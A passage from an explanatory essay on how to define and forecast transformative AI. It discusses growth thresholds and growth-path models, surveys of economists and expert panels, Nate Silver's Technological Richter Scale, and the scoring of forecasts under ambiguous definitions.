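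Neither threshold applies to the lowest level, which doesn't require faster growth.

A numerical threshold is also less exact than it looks. "At least 3 to 5 times" leaves it unclear whether a fourfold rise is enough, and the historical average depends on the period chosen. According to Brookings' *Machines of Mind*, American labour productivity grew by over 3% a year from the Second World War to the early 1970s and then slowed sharply. If the baseline were a fast period in which productivity grew by 2% a year, AI would have to raise that rate to between 6% and 10%.

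The thresholds also need to specify where growth must occur and for how long. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because the country had recently begun to pump oil, but this was not a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A definition could exclude such cases by requiring fast growth across the world for, say, ten years, but then people could apply it only in retrospect.

### Four paths for output

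Growth theorists also distinguish the paths that output could follow. In the equations below, *Y* is output, *Y*₀ is its starting value, *t* is time in years and *g* is the initial growth rate.

| Path | Equation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | *Y* = (1 + *x*)*Y*₀e^(*gt*), after adoption is complete | Output is permanently higher by a fraction *x*, but growth returns to *g* |
| Faster steady growth | *Y* = *Y*₀e^(*ht*), with *h* greater than *g* | Growth settles at a higher rate |
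| Type I | Growth rate = *g*e^(*at*), with *a* greater than 0 | Growth rises without limit, but output is finite on every date |
| Type II | Growth rate = *cY*^*φ*, with *c* and *φ* greater than 0 | Output becomes infinite on a particular date |

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones introduced the names Type I and Type II in their work on AI and growth. Suppose the growth rate on a Type II path starts at 3% and doubles whenever output doubles (*φ* = 1). The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. Because each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years. In general, output becomes infinite after 1/(*φg*) years, where *g* is the starting growth rate.

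Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what AI would have to do to put the economy on these paths. At present, machines mostly need people to work alongside them, so a shortage of labour holds back growth. If machines could replace workers completely, output would be

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *B* is what each worker produces and *A* is roughly the number of new machines that each machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 0.5, people invest 40% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year, and output eventually grows at the same rate without any further inventions. If inventors also keep raising *A* at a constant rate, growth follows a Type I path.

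Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. This definition is based on the structure of the economy, so it doesn't require comparison with a historical average.

Their model also shows that thresholds based on total factor productivity can miss very rapid growth. If land is a fixed input that earns 5% of all income, and machines earn nearly all the rest, then in the long run output grows 20 times (1/0.05) as fast as total factor productivity. With productivity growing at an ordinary 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year because machines would keep building more machines. The economy would double in size about every four years but still not meet the 2025 threshold.

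Type II growth requires feedback from research. It depends partly on the return to research effort, which also governs intelligence explosions. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of this return of about 1/3 for the whole economy and about 5 for semiconductors. If AI automated research but not production, Type II growth would require a return above 1.

If AI automated both research and production, Type II growth would require a much lower return to research. In the simplest version of the model, the return has to exceed 1 minus capital's share of income, so the pessimistic estimate of 1/3 is enough if capital's share is above two thirds. Capital's share is now around 40%, but it would be close to 95% after full automation. The pessimistic estimate therefore rules out Type II growth only while production still needs people.

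Infinite output is physically impossible, so a Type II equation describes growth that accelerates until something outside the model, possibly a limit on energy, stops it. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it could match the rate of incoming sunlight in little more than 30 years. At 3% a year, that would take nearly three centuries.

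These paths don't rank changes by how soon people would notice them. If growth started at 3% and the growth rate itself rose by 2% a year, the economy would be on a Type I path but would take 115 years to reach 30% growth. Steady 20% growth starting next year would change people's lives much sooner.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives historical examples of how inventions affect productivity growth, including the light bulb. Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, so productivity grew faster while firms were installing them. Once every workplace had them, they stopped adding to growth, although output per hour stayed higher.

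Baily and colleagues use the dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, as their example of a general purpose technology. Its successive improvements and uses produced a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, so productivity grew faster for longer. They call the compound microscope, which improved research itself, an "invention of a method of invention" and say that such inventions permanently raise productivity growth by making research cheaper.

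"Generative AI at the Crossroads: Light Bulb, Dynamo, or Microscope?" concludes that generative AI resembles the dynamo, because it is spreading and improving and people are building other products on it, and also the microscope, because researchers use it to analyse data and write code. The paper adds that generative AI's effect on growth depends on how quickly firms adopt it.

Economists disagree about whether an invention that improves research, such as the microscope, raises growth permanently. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In their model, a single boost to research eventually produces a larger stock of ideas, but the stock doesn't keep growing faster. The microscope would then raise the level of output once, as the light bulb did, but much more slowly. To keep growth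 high, someone would have to keep inventing better research tools, and people who expect AI to improve itself think this will happen.

### Levels based on the share of tasks

Researchers can also ask how much of people's work AI could do, instead of measuring growth. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee did this in the summer of 2018 for the survey *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They approached people at three AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague, and 164 completed the questionnaire. It asked when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. It did not mention "transformative AI" or "human-level AI".

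For the two higher shares, the survey distinguished between many systems that could do the tasks collectively and a single broadly capable system. Respondents gave the number of years until they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Counted from 2018, the median answers were:

| AI could do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, with many systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2046 |
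| 90% of tasks, with many systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% of tasks, with one system | 2033 | 2050 | 2078 |
| 99% of tasks, with many systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% of tasks, with one system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than other respondents. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer that the researchers interpreted as "never".

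The survey defined transformative AI by how much human work it *replaces*, but these questions were about what would be *feasible*, and employers may not use AI for everything it can do.

A list of tasks also goes out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe in their 2024 draft that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People found other work, much of which would have made no sense to someone living then. The 2018 survey partly avoided this problem by limiting the list to current tasks, but the same wording in a later survey refers to a different list.

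Automating the same share of work can have different effects on employment. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the American research organisation EIG, considers lawyers who hand 90% of their tasks to AI. The remaining 10% might expand to fill the day, so that each lawyer handled many more cases. But if clients didn't want much more legal work, firms would need fewer lawyers.

The task model that Trammell and Korinek use can convert these shares into output. Suppose all tasks are equally important, machines do a share *b* of them at no cost, and all workers move to the rest. If the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*). If firms can partly make up for a shortage of one task with more of another, output rises further. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues assume, the factor is 1/(1 − *b*)².

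| Share of tasks that machines do | Output, fixed proportions | Output, some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These figures are upper limits because real machines are not free. Still, the 80% row is a reasonable check on the model, since income per person in Britain has grown more than tenfold since 1800.

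Raising the share of tasks automated from 90% to 99% multiplies output by more than raising it from 50% to 90% does. The survey's threshold of 50% may be quite low. If AI took fifty years to automate half of today's tasks, even a fourfold rise in output over that time would mean growth of only 2.8% a year, about as fast as the world economy already grows.

Speed therefore matters as much as the share. Korinek and colleagues, who wrote their paper for an institute at the AI company Anthropic, modelled three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

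| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Growth of GDP | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

They attach no probabilities to these scenarios. In the extreme one, AI easily passes the 2025 productivity threshold while affecting well under half of all tasks, because the whole change happens within a few years. In a slower transition, AI could replace people in most of today's work without productivity ever growing three times as fast as usual.

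The faster growth in the extreme scenario could also be temporary. If AI stopped improving in 2030 and firms finished adopting it soon afterwards, growth would fall back towards 2% a year after briefly reaching 15%.

### What forecasters expect

Later surveys suggest that AI researchers now expect AI to take over people's work sooner than they did in 2018. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. That is about 20 years earlier than the 2018 survey's estimate for 99% of tasks, although the questions in the two surveys were different.

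Karger and colleagues' own survey was mainly about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the thousands of experts invited took part, but the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region.

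Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all the freelance programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and works as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

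Participants then forecast growth, first overall and then on the assumption that each scenario came true. The median forecasts for the late 2040s were:

| Group | GDP growth, overall | GDP growth, rapid scenario | Growth of total factor productivity, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
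| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Recent growth in total factor productivity is about 1% a year, so even the lower end of the 2025 threshold is about 3%. No group's median reaches 3% in the rapid scenario. The typical economist in the survey therefore thinks AI could surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still not be transformative by the standard other economists have proposed.

The rapid scenario's 3.5% growth would still double the economy in 20 years, instead of the 28 it takes at 2.5%. American GDP in 2050 would be about 25% larger than in the overall forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was that adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers.

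The survey covered only average growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it could have missed a burst of growth between those periods. If AI caused a boom in the 2030s that was over by 2045, an accurate forecast for both periods might look ordinary. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they combined people's full probability distributions, so the combined distributions can't distinguish a forecast of 12% from one of 30%. Some AI experts did forecast growth above 10%.

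Forecasts of AI's abilities don't always match forecasts of growth. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about eight tasks that ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to do six of them as well as a skilled professional by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, respondents expected only 2.4% a year up to 2030, about the same as now.

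### Whether productivity has risen yet

There is no clear evidence so far of the pervasive rise in productivity that marks the middle level, transformative AI. Karger and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and say AI's effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from normal fluctuations.

The blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* has a more confident title, though its subtitle says the author should have written "probably". It describes a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if American labour productivity grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. He could win even if productivity grows much more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s. Because the bet is on output per hour, heavy spending on data centres could also help him win without much improvement in how other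 firms work.

Studies of particular jobs have found large productivity gains from AI. Baily and colleagues cite one in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive and another in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. But they also cite a 2025 McKinsey report that 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings.

Employment figures are no clearer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale, but an employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. The earlier version of that study found a 13% relative decline in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it was not closely related to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

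The national figures are unlikely to show a large effect yet. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was suited to about 14% of work tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it about 10% of the time on those tasks, or for about 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work 57% more productive, the top of the range they assume for 2026, overall productivity would rise by less than 1%.

Early investment can also hide the gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises research on a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganisation and training that the statistics don't count as investment, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. In earlier work on AI, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson warned that most national statistics would miss the full benefits of new technologies.

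The current data are therefore consistent with very different futures. In Korinek and colleagues' model, nearly all of the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. A government that waited for a clear signal in the productivity figures could have very little time to respond.

### How far AI will go

Some writers expect AI to remain an ordinary general purpose technology, which would put it on the middle level at most. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that organisations must then change to use the products well. They expected this last step to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

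Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued in a 2023 essay for *The Gradient*, a magazine about AI, that the tasks hardest to automate would limit growth. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and its share of spending shrinks, so industries with slower productivity growth make up more of the economy. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive and is now too small a part of rich economies to make them grow quickly. Their argument about bottlenecks has held up better than their doubts about AI's abilities.

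The lowest estimates come from models of tasks that AI can already help with. According to Karger and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the near term. The 2025 threshold requires an increase roughly 30 times as large. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Benjamin Jones thinks that the familiar delays from experiments, regulation and adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

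By contrast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing a statement that AI could cause a transformation larger than the industrial revolution in far less time, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's economic impact is closing fast* reports that Acemoglu was among them. Signing was consistent with his low estimate, which covers the near-term use of existing abilities, because the statement concerns AI that might become much more powerful.

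The main disagreement is about whether machines will remain unable to do some necessary kind of work. If they do, the economy can grow only as fast as people can do that work, however cheap everything else becomes. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that had all of them could also do any new jobs that people invented. This is a strong argument that full automation is possible, but it doesn't establish when full automation will happen. It also allows for people to keep some jobs, such as those in childcare, sport or religious services, because customers want a person to do them.

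People also disagree about how quickly AI will be adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, schools and government offices, which have to change slowly and have few competitors. It is weaker for industries in which a new company could use AI for nearly everything from the start and undercut its rivals. Electric factories took decades to spread despite having the same advantage, but software companies don't have to wait for new buildings, so they might change first.

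The slow-adoption view fits what has happened so far, but this is weak evidence for it because both sides could have expected small effects while people used AI for so little of their work. Better AI may not settle the dispute. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

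### What growth measures miss

AI weapons could change war as much as nuclear weapons did and, like them, barely show up in growth statistics. An arms race might even raise GDP, since GDP includes government spending on missiles and drones. A growth threshold would also miss a dictatorship built on AI surveillance if the economy ran normally.

Political and economic power could also shift while the economy grows. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig on how AI might reverse a traditional advantage of markets over central planning. Central planners have struggled because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If AI could collect and process that knowledge, central decisions might become more efficient than markets, and whoever controlled the AI would become very powerful. Output could rise at the same time, so a measure of growth would show an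 improvement but not the shift in power.

GDP also omits much of what people get free. If a family replaces a paid tutor with a free AI tutor that is just as good, the child learns as much but measured output falls. Agrawal and colleagues cite Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that current statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. AI could therefore change education or medicine far more than GDP figures indicate.

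Growth also doesn't measure who benefits. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Workers' total income is only 0.5% higher, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. An economy in which everyone became 32% richer would rank the same on a growth scale.

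## Forecasting AI's impact on a ten-level scale

A growth threshold can miss a new kind of weapon or a shift in who holds power. The Technological Richter Scale is meant to include such changes, because it ranks technologies by their overall effect on society. Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting American elections, introduced it in his book *On the Edge* (2024).

Silver borrowed two features of the scale Charles Richter devised for earthquakes in 1935. Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each level represents roughly ten times as much impact as the level below. Higher levels are also rarer, with about ten inventions at level 6 for each one at level 7.

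*AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Silver's descriptions of all ten levels. The bottom four are for ideas that hardly anyone notices. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 2 might be a better way to brine a chicken, known only to one family. An idea reaches level 3 with a patent or prototype and level 4 when somebody pays for it. The table below describes the upper six levels and matches each to the nearest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels.

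| Level | What it takes | Examples | Nearest of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercial success and importance within a category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers | None |
| 6 | Disruption of one field, with some ripples beyond it | Post-it notes, the video recorder | None |
| 7 | A measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards, social media | Narrowly transformative, if the change is practically irreversible |
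| 8 | Broad disruption throughout society | Electricity, cars, the internet | Transformative (the middle level) |
| 9 | A permanent change in the course of history | Agriculture, the wheel, the printing press | Radically transformative |
| 10 | A new epoch for the planet | The rise of humans | Radically transformative |

Silver has no equivalent of the seismograph, which let Richter calculate an earthquake's magnitude. Nobody has measured the impact of credit cards in any unit, so "ten times" is only a rough impression.

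People who like the scale still disagree about where inventions belong on it. Silver puts the microwave oven at 6 and blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s. But thezvi thinks blockchain is a low 6 at best, and that credit cards could plausibly be an 8. To check, thezvi polled readers on pairs of inventions. Blockchain lost heavily to inventions from level 6, and microwaves lost to inventions from level 7. Polls like these can rank inventions but can't settle where level 6 ends and level 7 begins.

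### Where the two scales disagree

Nuclear weapons are at level 9 on Silver's scale but only narrowly transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's. Silver admits they are an odd case, since they have little obvious effect on daily life in a country with a nuclear umbrella. He ranks them by expected value, weighting the size of each possible outcome by its probability. Nuclear weapons were the first invention that could destroy humanity, so even a small chance of that greatly raises their ranking. Silver puts electricity at level 8, below nuclear weapons, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it above them.

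By the same reasoning, AI could reach level 9 without changing most people's lives, as long as it created a serious risk of catastrophe. A forecaster who counts only effects that have already happened would rate the same AI much lower.

Silver puts the printing press at level 9 with agriculture, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve their top level, "radically transformative", for changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Printing changed religion, science and government over several centuries, so it looks more like electricity than the start of farming. Someone who expects AI to be "a 9" may therefore be expecting only the middle level, "transformative".

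Silver's level 10 has no separate counterpart among the three levels. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses "Richter 10.0 AI" for AI that can do almost anything people can, together with equally capable robots and major advances in materials and manufacturing, and ranks this above the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's picture of radically transformative AI, in which AI systems can do most economically relevant tasks, is similar, but they place it on a par with the industrial revolution rather than above it.

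Silver also doesn't generally require a change to be irreversible. He describes inventions at level 9 as having "unalterably" changed history, but doesn't use the word for lower levels. A broad but temporary disruption might therefore qualify for level 8, though not for any of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys about AI in June 2025 and plans to continue them until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, says that 76 of them are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

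In the first survey, participants divided 100% among levels 5 to 10 according to how likely they thought AI was to have each level of "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. In the question, level 7 was described as the technology of the decade, level 8 as the technology of the century and level 9 as the technology of the millennium. The industrial revolution was also added to the examples for level 9, which brings that level closer to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level.

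The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These are the average probabilities from the two rounds:

| Group and year | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
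| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| General public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

In 2026 the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, while superforecasters gave them 23% and 8.5%. Both groups thought AI would more likely than not matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, and gave roughly a one-in-three chance that it would matter more. The public was more cautious in both years.

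Some of the change between rounds could come from different people taking part, so the institute also compared the answers of people who completed both. It calculated the average level that each group expected:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most popular choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

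The averages rose only slightly, but some individual forecasts changed much more, in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. AI's abilities improved greatly in those nine months, so it is a little surprising that so many people lowered their forecasts. Some may have had good reasons, while others may just have read the levels differently the second time.

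The written explanations from 2025 suggest that forecasters read the scale differently. Many who forecast a high level thought AI had already reached level 7, and a few argued for level 8, citing its effects on education, energy and geopolitics. Those who forecast a low level often put the AI of 2025 at 5 or 6, and one called it an extension of the internet. Both groups were rating the same technology in the same year, so their disagreement about 2040 was probably at least partly about the scale.

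The forecasters also disagreed about the future itself. Those who forecast greater impact argued that AI is unlike earlier inventions because it adds to intelligence and can help improve itself. Those who forecast less impact expected shortages of energy and chips, and many bottlenecks that would become visible only once everything around them sped up. One compared these bottlenecks to the Suez Canal, where a blockage costs more when there is more shipping.

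The panel gave level 9 about twice the probability of level 10, but thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and stopping there, because AI that powerful would probably soon lead to machines smarter than people. On that view, most of the probability above level 8 should be on level 10. The experts may expect progress to stall between the two levels, or just expect level 10 to come after 2040.

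### Why average levels can mislead

The levels form an ordinal scale, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them may not be. League positions, similarly, show which team is ahead but not by how much. An average of 8.06 treats the steps from level 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 as equal, which nobody has shown them to be.

Averaging impact instead of levels can change which of two forecasters seems to expect more from AI. Suppose one is certain of level 8, while the other gives a 60% chance to level 7 and 40% to level 9. Their average levels are 8 and 7.8, so the first seems to expect more. But if each level has ten times the impact of the one below, level 7 could count as 1 unit of impact, level 8 as 10 and level 9 as 100. The first forecaster then expects 10 units, and the second expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or about 41.

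The same calculation changes the panel's result. If level 8 counts as 1 unit, the experts' average forecast in 2026 was

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 14 units

The lower levels add almost nothing to the expected impact. Level 9 is worth 10 units, so the experts' forecast has an expected impact above level 9, not just above level 8. About 80% of that impact comes from the 11% chance of level 10.

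If the scale is logarithmic, averaging the levels is a reasonable way to stop extreme outcomes from dominating, and a rise of 0.20 would mean that the typical forecast had grown by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. But Murphy and colleagues describe the scale as only "roughly logarithmic", and without a unit of impact we can't tell how rough the approximation is.

Comparing the chances of reaching each level or higher is safer, because these depend only on the order of the levels, not on their numbering. Between 2025 and 2026, the chance experts gave to level 8 or above rose from 63% to 70%, and to level 9 or above from 32% to 35%. In 2026, experts also gave higher chances than superforecasters of reaching levels 8, 9 and 10.

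### Resolution by panel judgement

For most of its questions, the institute plans to check forecasts against published data, such as official employment figures. Where no data exist, it may ask the panel for its best estimate on the date in question. It can also reward forecasters for how their answers compare with other participants'. This method doesn't require a known outcome, but it risks rewarding agreement more than accuracy.

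The institute does none of this for the Technological Richter Scale. It told participants that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective" and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful and informative explanations.

The institute could still have resolved the question by asking a panel in December 2040 to vote on AI's level, but it would have had to specify in advance what the voters should compare. Twenty years after Edison's first power station opened, electricity had barely changed most factories. If voters compared AI in 2040 with electricity after a similar period, they might easily judge AI's impact to be greater. They would judge it to be much smaller if they compared it with everything electricity has made possible since. The institute would also have had to define "net impact", because an AI that did enormous good and enormous harm could have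 a huge impact if voters added the two, or almost none if they subtracted one from the other.

A numerical threshold for economic growth would avoid a vote, but it would leave out much that Silver's scale can include.

The panel's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows how a vote can settle a forecasting question clearly, even if people dispute the verdict. The institute defined AGI by the system's cost and how well it does non-physical jobs, then asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. The median forecast was 80%, and the median expected date, if a majority did agree, was 2050.

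### A vote share reported as a probability

An earlier question about the pace of AI progress used the panel's judgement in a more confusing way. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by the end of 2030, similar to those in Karger and colleagues' survey of economists. It then asked what *percentage of panellists* would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. Superforecasters answered 14% for rapid progress, and the public 26%.

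The first version of the institute's report presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election could be 70% or 90%, but not 55%.

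Two panellists with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. One might be sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. This person sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none of them does. The expected share is then

0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

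Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by their squared error, so the second panellist's best answer is the expected value, 23%, which minimises that error on average. If they had used the absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, 0%.

The 23% can be read as the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals the chance of rapid progress only under special assumptions, such as that the whole panel will agree and be right.

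Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He argued that the approach relies on the wisdom of crowds and lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no official data. But by 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The people who wrote the question mistook a vote share for a probability, so some respondents probably did too, especially after reading several pages of scenarios. Correcting the report doesn't fix their answers. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters understood it in opposite ways. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers based on different readings of the question. The forecasts on Silver's scale don't have this problem, because forecasters were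 asked directly for probabilities.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, and that offering it as the lowest option might lead people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. By late 2026, AI had gone beyond the slow scenario in software and mathematics, which supports the institute's choice at least in those fields. But the general worry about wording is justified. Bouchard cites a survey of AI researchers in which replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moved the median date for full automation by 69 years.

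### Ambiguity and vagueness

Dividing transformative AI into levels is a good remedy for ambiguity, which arises when people use one term for different things. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 50% chance to "transformative AI by 2035". They seem to agree. But Ana uses the term for changes as large as the industrial revolution, and Ben uses it for any practically irreversible change, even to a single domain such as warfare. When they restate their forecasts by the highest level that AI will have reached, they get:

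| Highest level reached by the end of 2035 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| Narrowly transformative | 15% | 35% |
| Transformative (the middle level) | 30% | 13% |
| Radically transformative | 50% | 2% |

Ana and Ben both said "50%", which didn't show how much their forecasts differ. Ana gives an 80% chance to the middle level or higher, while Ben gives 15%. She also thinks radical transformation is 25 times as likely as he does.

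Grading can also reveal that people agree. If Carl had the same expectations as Ana but used "transformative" for the middle level and above, he would have said 80% where she said 50%. They might have argued about those numbers without disagreeing about what will happen.

Silver's scale can help in the same way. thezvi thinks discussions of AI risk would improve if people who expect AI to have about as much impact as the internet said so, and added whether they would worry if the impact were greater. People often disagree about how powerful AI will become rather than about how dangerous very powerful AI would be.

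Vagueness, by contrast, remains even when people mean the same thing by a term. Suppose that by 2035 AI has permanently changed offices, schools and the media but has hardly touched farming, building or the care of old people. Ana and Ben could agree on these facts and on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, and still disagree about whether AI has changed "most important aspects of life". Adding levels can't solve this, because each boundary has borderline cases of its own, as in the argument about credit cards. A yes-or-no term has one boundary, three levels and "none" have three, and Silver's ten levels have nine.

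More boundaries don't necessarily make forecasts less useful, though. When a forecast is spread over several levels, a dispute about one boundary doesn't affect the others, whereas a yes-or-no forecast depends entirely on a single boundary.

A scoring rule can make this precise. At each boundary, take the forecaster's probability that AI will end up above it. Subtract 1 if AI does end up above it and 0 if it doesn't, then square the result. The total over all the boundaries is called the ranked probability score, and lower scores are better. Ana's probabilities for the three boundaries are 95%, 80% and 50%, while Ben's are 50%, 15% and 2%. Their scores would be:

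| What the judges decide in 2035 | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 0.27 |
| Narrowly transformative | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Transformative (the middle level) | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Radically transformative | 0.29 | 1.93 |

Ana wins if the judges decide that AI's impact is transformative or radically transformative, and Ben wins if they decide that it is narrowly transformative or "none". The winner therefore depends only on the boundary between narrowly transformative and transformative. Ana and Ben would do well to agree in advance on what counts as "most important aspects of life", but they could leave the definition of a radical change fairly loose.

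Spreading probability also makes each boundary matter less. The decision on a borderline case changes a forecaster's score by the difference between 1 and twice the probability they gave at that boundary. The change is 0.9 for someone who said 95%, which is almost the largest possible, and zero for someone who said 50%. This is an advantage when people are unsure, but it isn't a reason to hedge, because a 50% forecast can't score very well or very badly.

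### Forecasts that nobody can score

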